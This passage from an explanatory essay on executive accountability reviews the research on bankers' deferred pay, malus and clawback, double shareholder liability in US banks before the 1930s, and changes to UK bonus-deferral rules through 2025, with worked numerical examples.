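# Personal accountability for executives: deferred pay, clawbacks and named responsibility, from banking to AI

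## Why executives can gain from risks that ruin their firms

Executive accountability rules make a company's senior managers personally bear some of the harm their decisions cause. Most of the rules in force today come from banking. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators told banks to hold back part of their executives' bonuses for several years and to take bonuses back when things went wrong. Some countries also made each bank name the manager responsible for each part of its business. Lawmakers have since applied related rules outside finance, including criminal penalties. Some proposals would extend such rules to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

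The argument for such rules starts from the timing of pay. Besides a salary, bank executives get variable pay, mostly bonuses and share awards, which depends on results and is usually set once a year. The profit on a risky position shows up in this year's results, but any loss may come after the executive has spent the bonus or left. A bonus also can't fall below zero, however much the bank loses. Shareholders bear the losses first. Once their money is gone, the rest falls on creditors and depositors, on taxpayers if the government steps in, and on the wider public if the trouble spreads to other banks. Anya Kleymenova and A. İrem Tuna, two accounting researchers, argue in Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016) that executives therefore have little incentive to consider the full cost of a failure.

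Suppose a bank can take a position that earns £100m a year for three years and then, in the fourth year, has a 20% chance of losing £2bn. The bank makes £300m for certain but has an expected loss of £400m (20% of £2bn), so on average the position loses £100m. The executive in charge gets 1% of each year's profit, which is £3m over the three years, and keeps it even if the bank later takes the loss. A partner who took 1% of the losses as well as the profits would have a 20% chance of having to pay £20m. That partner would lose £1m on average, and so would turn the position down.

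The gap widens with tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. If a disaster has a 2% chance of striking each year, about two in three executives will finish a twenty-year career without one and collect twenty years of bonuses for what looks like skill.

### The diagnosis after 2008

The Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities and international bodies that soon became the Financial Stability Board, set out the official version of this argument in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). It compared a trader who closes every position by the evening with a colleague who makes long-term loans, which bring in large fees at once but may go bad over many years. If the two showed the same profit this year, many banks would pay them about the same. The Forum also noted that bonuses had risen steeply in good years and fallen much less in bad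 ones, because banks feared that staff would leave. It recommended that pay shrink with losses as readily as it grows with gains, and that banks delay payment until the risks have had time to play out.

The Forum called pay one of many factors in the crisis. It cited surveys in which over 80% of market participants thought pay practices had helped the risks build up, but opinions gathered after a crash are weak evidence about its cause. Several commentators concluded that pay had nothing to do with the crisis, because bank chiefs owned so many of their own banks' shares that they must have misread the risks. Many of them had lost fortunes. At Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, the two Wall Street investment banks that collapsed in 2008, each chief executive's holding had lost more than $900m from its peak in early 2007.

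*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) uses the two banks' securities filings to examine how much executives took out before the banks failed. It covers five top executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008 and excludes their salaries.

| In January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman Brothers, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Net cash from selling shares | $1,106m | $850m |
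| Value of holdings left after the collapse | $29m | nil |
| Total | $1,462m | $1,014m |
| Value of holdings at the start of the period | $798m | $601m |
| Net gain | $664m | $413m |

Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses. Both made executives wait five years before selling most share awards, but the executives had worked there for so long that they could sell another batch of older awards each year. Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their investment.

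The executives evidently did not see the collapse coming, since in 2007 they still held many shares that they could have sold, and they would have been much richer had their banks survived. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore concluded only that the pay arrangements gave executives a reason to chase short-term results even if doing so raised the chance of disaster at some unknown date. They did not claim to show that anyone acted on that reason. The totals also leave out what the same ten people would have made by running safer banks, and the strength of the incentive depends on that comparison.

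### The contrary finding

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 American banks and found little sign that bad incentives explained which ones did badly. Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, the average chief executive lost $31.5m on shares and the median one lost $5.1m. More than three-quarters reported no share sales in that time. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched for hedging deals, which would have let chief executives shed the risk while keeping their shares, and found none. Banks that paid large cash bonuses did no worse than others after adjustment for differences such as size. Banks whose chief executives had the most money tied to the share price did worse, and a stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's explanation was that these executives took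 risks they believed would benefit shareholders, and were as surprised by the outcome as everyone else.

Part of the disagreement is about which years of share sales to count. Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted sales from 2007 onwards. At Bear Stearns about $990m of the $1.1bn in share sales came before 2007, and at Lehman about $730m of the $850m. An executive can sell shares steadily for seven years and still lose a great deal on the ones they keep.

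Bhagat and Bolton (2014), in *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation*, studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions over 2000–2008 and largely agreed with Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann. Their earlier working paper, *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, made a stronger case. It rejected the idea that the losses came from unforeseen risk and stated that pay incentives "led to" excessive risk-taking, where the journal version has "correlated with". One of their figures was widely repeated: chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their own bank's shares than to buy them on the open market. An economist writing for Econlib (2011) called the paper overly simplistic and pointed out that shareholders can pay executives partly in restricted shares and options. This objection is fair, because someone who receives shares as wages will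 sell far more often than buy, whatever they think of the bank's prospects.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders, but Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argued in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that this match can itself be dangerous in a bank, because banks run mostly on borrowed money. Suppose the bank with the £2bn position has £1bn of shareholders' capital and pays out each year's profit as dividends. The shareholders collect £300m for certain and face a 20% chance of losing their £1bn, an expected loss of £200m, so their expected gain is £100m. Creditors and taxpayers bear the other £1bn of any loss, so they expect to lose £200m and get nothing in return. An executive who served the shareholders perfectly would take the position. Bebchuk and Spamann therefore held that neither shareholder votes on pay nor more pay in restricted shares could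 solve the problem.

Their account would explain why banks fared worse where the chief executive had a larger stake. Consistent with it, Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis* that large American financial firms with heavy debts were significantly more likely to fail if the chief executive's wealth moved more with the share price. They found no such increase among firms with less debt, a difference that misjudgement alone would not obviously produce. Kogut and Harnal, using data on 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008, estimated that pay in shares and options raised the probability of default and that cash bonuses lowered it, which does not fit well with the popular view that the bonus culture caused the crisis. None of these studies settles cause and effect, since a bank that wants to take risks may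 choose both the pay scheme and the kind of person who likes it.

Bebchuk and colleagues thought reform could go ahead without an answer, because a bad incentive that did no harm last time might do harm next time. That is reasonable, but if misjudgement explains most of what happened, pay rules would have prevented little of it, because an executive who sees no danger has no reason to fear a penalty.

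### The tools

Regulators and courts have six main ways of changing what an executive stands to lose.

| Tool | What the executive can lose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral: the bank holds back part of a bonus for some years | The use of the money in the meantime | From the award until vesting, the point at which the pay becomes the executive's own property |
| Malus: the bank cuts or cancels deferred pay | Some or all of what the bank still holds | Before vesting |
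| Clawback: the executive must repay | Money or shares already received | After vesting, for as long as the contract or the law allows |
| Fine | Money from any source, including savings that have nothing to do with the job | After a regulator or court finds a breach |
| Industry ban | Future earnings and standing in the industry | From the date of the order, for some years or for life |
| Criminal liability | Liberty, along with money and reputation | After conviction |

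Deferring pay matters chiefly because it lets a bank withhold the money later (malus), which is much easier than recovering it. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) recommends that banks defer part of variable pay for at least three years. The deferred share should be perhaps 40 to 60% for senior executives and other material risk takers (employees whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk), and over 60% for the most senior. British regulators settled on a uniform four years in October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators finalise rules on remuneration reforms* (2025). The Board also wanted more than half of variable pay to be in shares or similar instruments, though the work of Kogut and Harnal gives some reason to question that preference.

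In 2009 the Financial Stability Board still wrote of clawing back unvested pay, a practice now called malus. Its *Supplementary Guidance to the FSB Principles and Standards on Sound Compensation Practices* (2018) distinguished malus from clawback and added a milder measure, in-year adjustment, in which the bank reduces a bonus it has not yet awarded.

An executive can lose pay without having done anything dishonest. Under *General guidance on the application of ex-post risk adjustment to variable remuneration* (2023), from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, firms should consider cutting the pay of people who could reasonably have known of a failure and did not act, and of senior staff whose position makes them accountable for it. Where both the responsibility and the damage are high, the starting point is a cut of up to 100%. The regulator also expects firms to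 freeze vesting during an investigation, so that they can still withhold the money once they have decided who was at fault.

Fines, bans and prosecutions can punish executives beyond the loss of pay, but each has limits. A fine can take no more than the executive owns, and the company may pay it through indemnification, a promise to cover its executives' fines, damages or legal costs, where the law permits. A ban harms a manager of 45 much more than one about to retire. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to the company, but prosecutors must prove a crime to a high standard, usually including some personal fault, and poor judgement about risk is seldom a crime.

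### What the penalties do to the bet

With full clawback, the executive in the example has an 80% chance of keeping the £3m and must return all of it if the loss comes. This cuts the expected pay from £3m to £2.4m. The executive would therefore give up the gamble only for a safe position that pays more than £2.4m, which would have to earn the bank over £80m a year for the three years. A safe position earning £60m a year would leave the bank £280m better off on average than the gamble, but the executive would still prefer the gamble because the safe position would pay only £1.8m.

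Deferral and malus on the Board's minimum terms have less effect. Suppose the bank defers 60% of each £1m bonus and releases it in equal parts over the next three years. When the loss surfaces in the middle of year four, £0.2m of the first bonus is still unvested, along with £0.4m of the second and £0.6m of the third. The bank can cancel this £1.2m, but the executive keeps £1.8m despite the £2bn loss. At the start, the bet had an expected value of £2.76m to the executive.

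To make the bet worth less than nothing, someone must impose a penalty on top of the clawback, and it must exceed £12m, because a 20% chance of losing £12m cancels out the £2.4m. In general, if B is the pay at stake and q the probability that the penalty actually lands, the penalty P must satisfy

P > B × (1 − q) / q.

The right-hand side is £12m when B is £3m and q is 0.2. A smaller penalty can still help, since anything above £3m is enough to make the executive choose the safe £60m position, which is a decent alternative to the gamble.

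These figures are for an executive who does not discount the future, is indifferent to risk and is certain to be caught. Dropping these assumptions can change the result substantially in either direction.

If an executive discounts future money by about 10% a year, the penalty has to rise to about £15.2m, because the bonuses arrive in years one to three but the penalty comes only at the end of year four. Deferring bonuses also makes them worth less even to executives who take no undue risk, and banks may respond by paying more.

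Dislike of risk, by contrast, lowers the penalty needed. For an executive who has £10m of other wealth and values each doubling of wealth equally, a penalty of about £6.5m is enough, because losing most of one's savings hurts far more than gaining £3m pleases. The same caution may also deter the executive from taking risks that the bank should take.

If investigators trace only half of such losses to the person responsible, q drops to 0.1 and the penalty must exceed £27m. Even when everyone can see a loss, the bank may be unable to recover the pay. The Financial Stability Forum warned that courts may enforce a clawback only if it depends on measures of loss that outsiders can observe and verify. It also noted that executives who expect to leave soon have more reason to take tail risks, and that a new employer can remove the deterrent by replacing the bonuses that a recruit forfeits. Executives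 might also protect themselves by buying insurance or betting against the bank's shares, and the Financial Stability Board's 2009 standards told banks to make their staff promise not to.

The calculation also assumes that the executive knows the odds. It would take a penalty of £147m to deter someone who sincerely puts the chance of disaster at 2% instead of 20%, and that person would in any case believe that the position earns the bank £260m on average. This is the executive Fahlenbrach and Stulz describe, and no plausible fine would change that person's mind. Rules might still help indirectly by giving the executive a reason to examine the odds more carefully.

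Finally, the executive must be able to pay. Lawyers and economists call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay for the harm they cause, and liability for the full amount deters such people too little. An executive with £5m in savings can lose at most that much on top of the clawback, and the bet is still worth £1.4m to that executive.

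## Bankers liable with their own property: American banks before the 1930s

Malus and clawback reach only the pay that an executive got from the bank. Until the 1930s, American law usually let a failed bank's creditors pursue its shareholders' other property, and the people who ran banks were typically large shareholders. The period therefore offers a strong test of whether bankers take fewer risks when they have more of their own property to lose.

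Under double liability, a shareholder in a failed bank lost the investment and could also owe up to the par value of the shares, which in those days was the amount shareholders had originally paid in. Someone with a $100 share could lose the $100 and owe up to $100 more. About half the states had imposed the rule by the early 1850s, according to Bodenhorn (2015) in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*. In the 1860s Congress applied it to every national (federally chartered) bank. Senator Sherman, one of the architects of that system, wanted the rule to keep shareholders and directors away from "hazardous operations". The rule was also cheap for the states. Of the 39 states that ever adopted it, 32 did so before they had a banking department, according to Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*.

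In the earlier example, the bank's shareholders wanted the risky position because it paid them £300m for certain against a 20% chance of losing their £1bn. If failure cost them a second £1bn, their expected loss would rise from £200m to £400m and they would refuse it. The actual deterrent was weaker, because par value made up only about half of shareholders' capital at the state-chartered banks of the 1920s. The extra bill would therefore be £500m, and the shareholders would break even on average.

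When a failed bank's assets did not cover its debts, a receiver (either a court appointee or the state banking department itself) charged the shareholders for the shortfall. Shareholders who sold their shares once the bank was in trouble stayed liable, and in some states a seller stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer turned out to be insolvent. The legal scholars Macey and Miller found that receivers enforced the rule strictly and courts widely upheld it, yet receivers collected just over half of what they demanded between 1865 and 1934. At that rate, the shareholders in the example would expect to gain £50m and would take the position after all. The average probably understates the threat to a rich bank president, since the shareholders who failed to pay were presumably those with little money left.

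### The New England marriages

States chose their own liability rules, so a comparison of strict and lenient states may reflect other differences between them. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing bankers who all faced double liability but whose households had different amounts at stake.

Under traditional common law, a wife's property became her husband's when they married, so a receiver could take it to pay his debts. From the 1840s, states began letting married women own property and protecting it from their husbands' creditors. These laws covered only couples who married after the law passed, so two bank presidents with equally rich wives could face different losses if one had married before the law and the other after.

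In a column for VoxEU, the three economists give the example of a banker with $100 who marries a woman with $100 and puts $75 into his bank. If the bank fails, he loses the $75 and owes up to $75 more. If the couple married before the law, they must pay whatever he owes out of their remaining $125. If they married after it, the receiver can take only the $25 left in the husband's name, so the most the household can lose falls from $150 to $100.

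The study covers national banks in New England from 1867 to 1880 and matches them to their presidents' marriage histories. A president ran the bank day to day and typically owned 10 to 20% of its shares. Banks whose presidents had married after a law held $7 to $10 more in risky assets (loans and securities) for every $100 of shareholders' capital. They also made more risky and fraudulent loans and were slower to admit losses on bad ones.

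A financial panic in 1873 was followed by a depression that lasted until 1878. During the depression, banks with protected presidents had a larger fall in earnings and lost more capital and deposits. These losses suggest that the banks had made riskier loans, whereas their higher lending alone could have reflected better opportunities.

The main threat to this result is that wedding dates are not random. Men who married after a law was passed tended to belong to a later generation, and they may have run banks differently for reasons unrelated to liability. Koudijs and his co-authors adjusted for age and for town and county characteristics. They also followed individual banks over time and found that leverage rose when a protected president replaced an unprotected one, or when a president's own marital status changed. This rules out permanent differences between banks as the explanation, but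 a bank that had decided to expand might also have picked a bolder president.

The wives' wealth provides better evidence. Leverage was higher only where the wife held a sufficiently large share of the couple's property, and earnings after 1873 fell most steeply among presidents with relatively rich wives. If the cause were youth or a more modern outlook, the wife's wealth should have made no difference. A rival explanation would also fit the leverage pattern. A husband who no longer controlled his wife's money had less to put into the bank, which could raise the ratio of loans to capital without any change in his appetite for risk. But this would not easily explain the hidden losses or the fraudulent loans.

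Liability might have done harm if it led bankers to turn away good borrowers. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that protecting bankers increased investment by firms in the same county, and the column reports no effect on manufacturers' adoption of steam power. It calls this evidence only suggestive. Koudijs told Waikar (2018), in *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?*, that finding the right amount of liability is "a tricky problem". His study shows the direction of the effect, but not how large a penalty would be too large.

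### Did double liability prevent failures?

Several studies compare banks under double liability with banks under single liability, where shareholders could lose only what they had invested. Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, used data from 1900 to 1915 and found that banks under stricter rules held fewer risky assets and had less volatile share prices. They were also less likely to move into risky assets after their net worth fell. Owners with limited liability have the most reason to take risks at that point, because depositors will bear most of any further loss. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in states with extra liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital.

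In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, Grossman (2001) found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. In his state-level figures for 1892 to 1930, single-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930.

Aldunate and his co-authors reached a different result for the Depression by following about 4,200 individual state-chartered banks until February 1933. They matched six single-liability states with neighbours that had double liability, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. Both sides of each match were in the same Federal Reserve district, because the central bank's regional branches responded very differently to the crisis. They also left out banks with no counterpart of similar size across the state line.

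| Outcome | Single-liability banks compared with double-liability banks | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Closed permanently | +3.1 percentage points | +20% |
| Taken over by another bank | +5.9 points | +69% |
| Closed temporarily | −0.9 points | −27% |
| Raised new capital after losses | +0.7 points | +33% |
| Any of these | +8.4 points | +29% |

About 37% of single-liability banks got into trouble, against just under 29% of the others. If liability made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Most of the gap comes from takeovers, which were usually a sign of distress during the Depression, though they need not be in ordinary times. In 84% of the deals with complete records, the merged bank wrote down its capital.

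Double liability is especially useful for isolating the effect of incentives because shareholders paid only after the bank had failed. Their money could not have kept it open, as more capital would have done, so any difference in survival must have come from how people behaved beforehand. Bank runs seem to have played a minor part, since overdue loans explained much more of the extra closures than heavy withdrawals did.

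The comparison involves only twelve states, which may have differed in other ways. Aldunate and colleagues checked capital requirements, lending restrictions, the quality of supervision and the rules on branches, and found no consistent pattern. Adjusting for all of these together reduced the gap from 8.4 points to 6.3. They also ran a difference-in-differences test, which subtracts the gap between the two states' national banks from the gap between their state-chartered banks. National banks had double liability everywhere, so any gap between them should reflect local conditions. The estimate rose to 10 points but became less certain, with about a one in ten probability of arising by chance.

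Depositors may have undone part of the benefit of double liability, because those who could count on the shareholders' property had less reason to watch the bank or to withdraw money when it took risks. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, tested this in New York, where all the banks in the study had double liability, and New Jersey, where only the national banks did. Between 1925 and mid-1929, single-liability banks held no less cash or capital than double-liability banks. In the Depression, the single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of deposits every six months, even though they paid higher interest. Anderson and colleagues concluded that double liability made deposits more stable but may have weakened depositors' discipline of banks. Aldunate's team interpreted such withdrawals as a sign that single-liability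 banks were in worse health.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aldunate and his co-authors also found no difference in borrowing or cash holdings before the Depression. Depositors could see and respond to both, but they could not easily see the quality of a bank's loans, which cash and capital ratios do not measure. For the same reason, Bodenhorn's finding that borrowing rose when states increased shareholders' liability is not strong evidence of recklessness. Creditors may have been willing to lend more to a bank because its owners were liable for more of its debts.

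Two other contrary results are harder to explain away. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 and found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets. Mitchener used county data for the same years and found no significant link between liability and bank closures, though his measure left out takeovers, where Aldunate's team found the largest effect. Overall, the evidence favours the view that personal exposure reduces risk. The marriage study is stronger evidence than the comparisons between states because it does not depend on the choices of a few legislatures.

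### Repeal, and the end of the owner-manager

Lawmakers nevertheless abandoned double liability soon after 1933. More than a third of the commercial banks open in 1929 had disappeared, and receivers were billing shareholders who were already in financial trouble. Share ownership had broadened during the boom of the 1920s, and many of these shareholders had never had any part in running a bank. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* (Wilson and Kane, 1996) examined how the rule lost its purpose at large banks. Resentment grew into a political movement for repeal. Double liability had not fully protected depositors either, and from 1934 federal deposit insurance protected them better. Macey and Miller thought the country "took a wrong turn" when it replaced double liability with deposit insurance. The repeal shows that a penalty that falls on thousands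 of bystanders during a slump is hard to sustain politically, but it is little help in judging whether the penalty had restrained the bankers.

Aldunate (2021), in a summary of *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, conjectured that double liability had worked mainly through directors and managers, because they owned so much of their banks. He inferred that putting more of today's decision-makers' own money at risk, such as through deferral and clawback, would probably make banks safer. Romano, Enriques and Macey, in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, would instead extend the liability of shareholders in the largest financial firms, because they argue that owners push managers to take risks. If Aldunate is right about how double liability worked, such a rule would do less now than in the 1920s, since most shareholders have little say in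 how a large bank is run.

It is still hard to draw conclusions about modern executives from the old bank presidents. A president who owned 15% of a bank's shares could lose that investment and then owe up to the shares' par value, which might be a large part of his fortune. Most salaried executives own a far smaller fraction of their firms, and pay rules do not affect their other savings. (Founders with large stakes in AI companies are more like the old presidents, although their liability is limited.) The old penalty also followed from the failure itself, so a receiver did not have to show which decision had caused the loss or who was at fault. Both are often difficult to establish in a large company. Because most banks operated in a single town or county, a president could also know his borrowers personally. The head of a global bank relies on reports from subordinates, and threatening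 that person's savings does not make the reports more accurate.

Even double liability may have been too mild to change much on its own. Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026), in *Choosing To Fail*, associate substantial personal liability with early and orderly bank closures, but find that managers' personal exposure played a smaller part in risk management at national banks under double liability. They also find that extended liability made credit contract more severely in downturns. Bankers whose own property is at risk have good reason to stop lending in a recession, even to sound businesses.

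Executives can also put their property out of reach, much as marriage laws did for some New England bankers. In 2009, as critics called for bankers to be sued personally, Lehman's former chief executive Dick Fuld transferred a $13.5m Florida house to his wife for $100, according to the VoxEU column. A rule that relies on personal wealth would need a way to deal with such transfers.

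## Bonus deferral in British banks since 2010

British regulators introduced a three-year deferral period for bankers' bonuses after the financial crisis, lengthened it to seven years for the most senior bankers in 2016 and cut it to four in 2025. Deferral prevents executives from hiding a bonus by transferring it to a spouse, as they might a house, because the bank still holds the money, although it covers only part of what they earn.

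### From three years to seven

Britain's first pay code applied to large banks and similar firms from January 2010. The Financial Services Authority's *Revising the Remuneration Code* (2010) set out a stricter version, which took effect a year later and implemented a new European Union directive. The Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, aimed to promote financial stability by "reducing the incentives for inappropriate risk-taking". The new code covered more than 2,500 additional firms, but small banks and firms that did not put their own balance sheets at risk could normally skip the rules on deferral and payment in shares.

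Larger banks had to defer at least 40% of each material risk taker's bonus, or at least 60% if the bonus exceeded £500,000. The minimum deferral period was "three to five years". Most banks chose three, according to *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (2022), by Bank of England economists Sakalauskaite and Harris. The deferred part could vest no faster than in equal annual instalments. At least half of both the immediate and deferred parts had to be in shares or similar instruments. Banks also had to apply malus if the employee misbehaved or made a serious error, if there was a serious failure of risk management, or if the results of the bank or business unit seriously worsened.

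Most firms accepted deferral in principle. They mainly complained that several other major countries had issued only guidance, so British banks would find it harder to recruit abroad. Some also thought it unjustified to cut individual employees' bonuses for the whole firm's poor performance. The Financial Services Authority kept the malus rule, and conceded that the rule on shares might make it harder for British firms to compete for staff.

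Malus cannot reduce the part of a bonus that the bank pays immediately. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, closed this gap with clawback. Its *Clawback* (2014) requires banks to be able to reclaim any bonus awarded since the start of 2015 for at least seven years after the award.

The regulator had first proposed a clawback period of six years from vesting. A bonus that vested after three years would have been at risk for nine years, and each further year of deferral would have added another year. Firms warned that this would discourage longer deferral. Counting from the award removes the problem, because an extra year of deferral replaces a year of clawback with a year of malus.

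The Prudential Regulation Authority also narrowed the grounds for clawback. A bank must make all reasonable efforts to recover pay after misbehaviour, serious error or a serious failure of risk management, but not after a downturn alone. Firms had argued that they would need stronger proof to reclaim pay than to withhold it, and the regulator agreed that clawback best suits people who bear some responsibility for what went wrong. The executive who took the £2bn gamble described earlier could therefore keep the vested bonuses unless the bank showed that the gamble involved an error or a failure of risk management.

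Regulators lengthened deferral for performance years starting in 2016. Senior managers had to wait seven years, with nothing vesting before the third, and certain other senior staff had to wait five. The regulators argued that three years was too short for many risks to come to light. They had planned five years for all other material risk takers, but firms persuaded them that this was disproportionate for junior staff, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *The carrot and the stick*. The clawback period for senior managers could also be extended from seven years to ten if an investigation was still open.

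In September 2016 the regulator also issued rules on buy-outs, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Prudential Regulation Authority Publishes Final Rules for Buy-Outs of Variable Remuneration*. In a buy-out, a new employer compensates a banker for the deferred bonuses they lost by leaving their previous job.

### The 2025 reform

In November 2024 the regulators proposed to cut the minimum deferral period to five years for senior managers and four for other material risk takers. After hearing from firms, they cut it to four years for all material risk takers, including senior managers, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025). Senior managers' bonuses can now start vesting after one year instead of three. The 60% deferral rate applies only to the part of a bonus above £660,000, and the rate on the rest is 40%. Banks may also apply the shorter periods to unvested bonuses from earlier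 years.

The table shows how these changes affect a senior manager who gets a £1m bonus every year from a bank that defers only the required minimum.

| | From 2011 | From 2016 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred part of each bonus | £600,000 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| When it vests, in equal parts | Years 1 to 3 | Years 3 to 7 | Years 1 to 4 |
| Clawback period | None required | 7 years, or up to 10 | 7 years, or up to 10 |
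| Total unvested pay of a long-serving manager, just after the yearly award | £1.2m | £3.0m | £1.17m |
| Pay the bank could cancel in the £2bn example | £1.2m | £1.8m | £1.05m |

A long-serving manager therefore stands to lose about 60% less through malus than under the 2016 rules, and slightly less than under the 2010 code. The bank can still recover the rest through clawback, if it can prove its case and the manager can pay.

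The regulator relied mainly on its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to emerge. In recent years, 70% came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half within three. The regulator also wanted to bring Britain closer to most other countries and help banks attract staff. It expected that lighter deferral might lead banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salaries, which would put more pay at risk.

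The 70% figure overstates the protection the four-year rule gives, because three-quarters of the deferred money now vests by the fourth year. More than half of bad outcomes emerge after the third year, when the bank can cancel at most £117,000 of a £1m bonus. The actual protection is slightly better, because the bank sets the bonus some months after the decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority replied to such concerns that a bank can also cut the same person's bonuses from other years and should freeze vesting once an investigation starts. Both measures work well for current employees, but much less well for someone who left three years ago.

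The reform was stricter in one respect. After a bad outcome, banks must now consider cutting the pay of the accountable managers further up the chain, as well as that of the people directly involved.

### Why a longer wait can backfire

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that deferring bonuses for longer may not make bankers more careful, because banks can change the other terms of bankers' contracts.

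In the model, a manager's care affects the bank's risk of failure for years afterwards. Shareholders can't observe this care, but each year the bank survives gives them more evidence that the manager was careful. They therefore promise a bonus payable at a set date if the bank has survived. A later date makes the bonus a better test of care, but it also costs more, because an impatient manager wants extra money for waiting. Without regulation, shareholders encourage too little care because they expect the government to bear part of the cost of a failure.

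A rule that delays bonuses works like a tax on shareholders because it makes some contracts more expensive. Shareholders will move towards more care if the rule adds more to the cost of contracts that induce little care than to the cost of those that induce more, and towards less care if it does the reverse.

A hypothetical manager has good offers elsewhere, so any contract must be worth £1m to her today. Each year of delay adds 10% to what the bank must pay to give her the same value. If a £1m bonus induces ordinary care when deferred for two years and extra care when deferred for four, the bank pays £1.21m for ordinary care and £1.464m for extra care.

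A four-year minimum deferral does not affect the contract for extra care, but the contract for ordinary care must change. Assuming for simplicity that evidence builds up evenly, four years of survival provide twice as much evidence as two, so deferring half the bonus gives the same incentive. The bank pays the other half immediately as salary. This contract costs £1.232m, slightly more than before. An eight-year minimum raises the cost of both contracts, but adds more to the contract for extra care because it has a larger bonus to defer.

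| Minimum wait | Cost of ordinary care | Cost of extra care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1.210m | £1.464m | £254,000 |
| 4 years | £1.232m | £1.464m | £232,000 |
| 8 years | £1.286m | £1.572m | £286,000 |

Shareholders who value extra care at £240,000 will pay for it only under the four-year rule. Those who value it at £270,000 would pay for it without any rule, but not under the eight-year rule. These numbers are illustrative, but Hoffmann and colleagues prove that sufficiently strict deferral requirements always reduce the care shareholders pay for, regardless of the manager's other offers and how fast the evidence arrives.

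A rule requiring moderate deferral reliably helps only when the manager has good outside offers. Those offers fix the total value of her pay, so the bank can't induce more care by paying her more. It has to pay the bonus later, when there is more evidence of whether she was careful. Contracts that induce care therefore already have long deferrals, and a moderate rule affects only contracts that don't.

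If the manager has poor outside offers, the bank can also buy more care with a bigger bonus. It might then pay twice as much for the higher level of care, on the same date as for the lower. Any compulsory delay would cost the bank twice as much on the larger bonus, so even a moderate rule would discourage care. The rule helps such managers only if waiting becomes more informative as care increases, which would be hard for a regulator to know.

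Clawback of bonuses adds little in this model, because the bonus already depends on survival and the bank can shift pay into salary. Only a clawback that also covers salary would prevent that shift, and it would help only for managers with good outside offers. British rules limit clawback to variable pay.

The model does not show how many years of deferral are too many, so it can't be used to judge whether seven years was a mistake. It also describes a manager who can bring down the whole bank, but the British rules covered 1,641 people at Barclays alone in 2017, and most of them presumably could not. In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that one rule can't suit executives, traders and risk managers. They would first make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank, because shareholders with more to lose would write safer contracts without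 being told how.

### How banks responded to longer deferral

When bonus deferral periods lengthened in 2016, regulators suggested that firms should not raise fixed pay to make up for the longer wait. Sakalauskaite and Harris tested whether banks compensated their staff anyway. They used confidential data on material risk takers at large British banks and ran a difference-in-differences analysis over 2014–17, comparing bankers whose deferral periods had lengthened with colleagues whose periods had not.

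Total pay rose about 3% more for the bankers who had to wait longer for their bonuses. Their fixed pay also rose faster, so better results and bigger bonuses do not explain the whole gap. The Senior Managers Regime, the rules on named responsibility, started in the same year and may have pushed up pay for the people it covered. But the increase also appeared among bankers with a five-year wait, whom the regime did not cover. The data do not record promotions, which could account for some of the difference, and some results lost statistical significance when Sakalauskaite and Harris left out one bank at a time.

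The increase was larger than the delay alone would justify. They calculated that, at an interest rate of 4%, stretching the wait from three to seven years costs a banker about 1.75% of the bonus when the bank defers half of it. That is less than 1% of total pay for someone whose bonus equals their fixed pay. The rest may compensate bankers for the greater risk of losing the money, which would mean they took malus seriously.

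Banks also cut back on voluntary deferral. In 2015 they deferred on average 4.7 percentage points more of the affected bankers' bonuses than the rules required. A year later this had dropped to 2.2 points, while for other staff it fell from 4.5 to 3.5. The amounts are small, and banks did not shift the affected bankers' pay from bonuses to salaries any more than they did for other staff, although under the model they should have. Still, the higher pay and lower voluntary deferral fit the model's basic claim that banks adjust the parts of pay that the rules don't restrict.

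### Did the code reduce risk?

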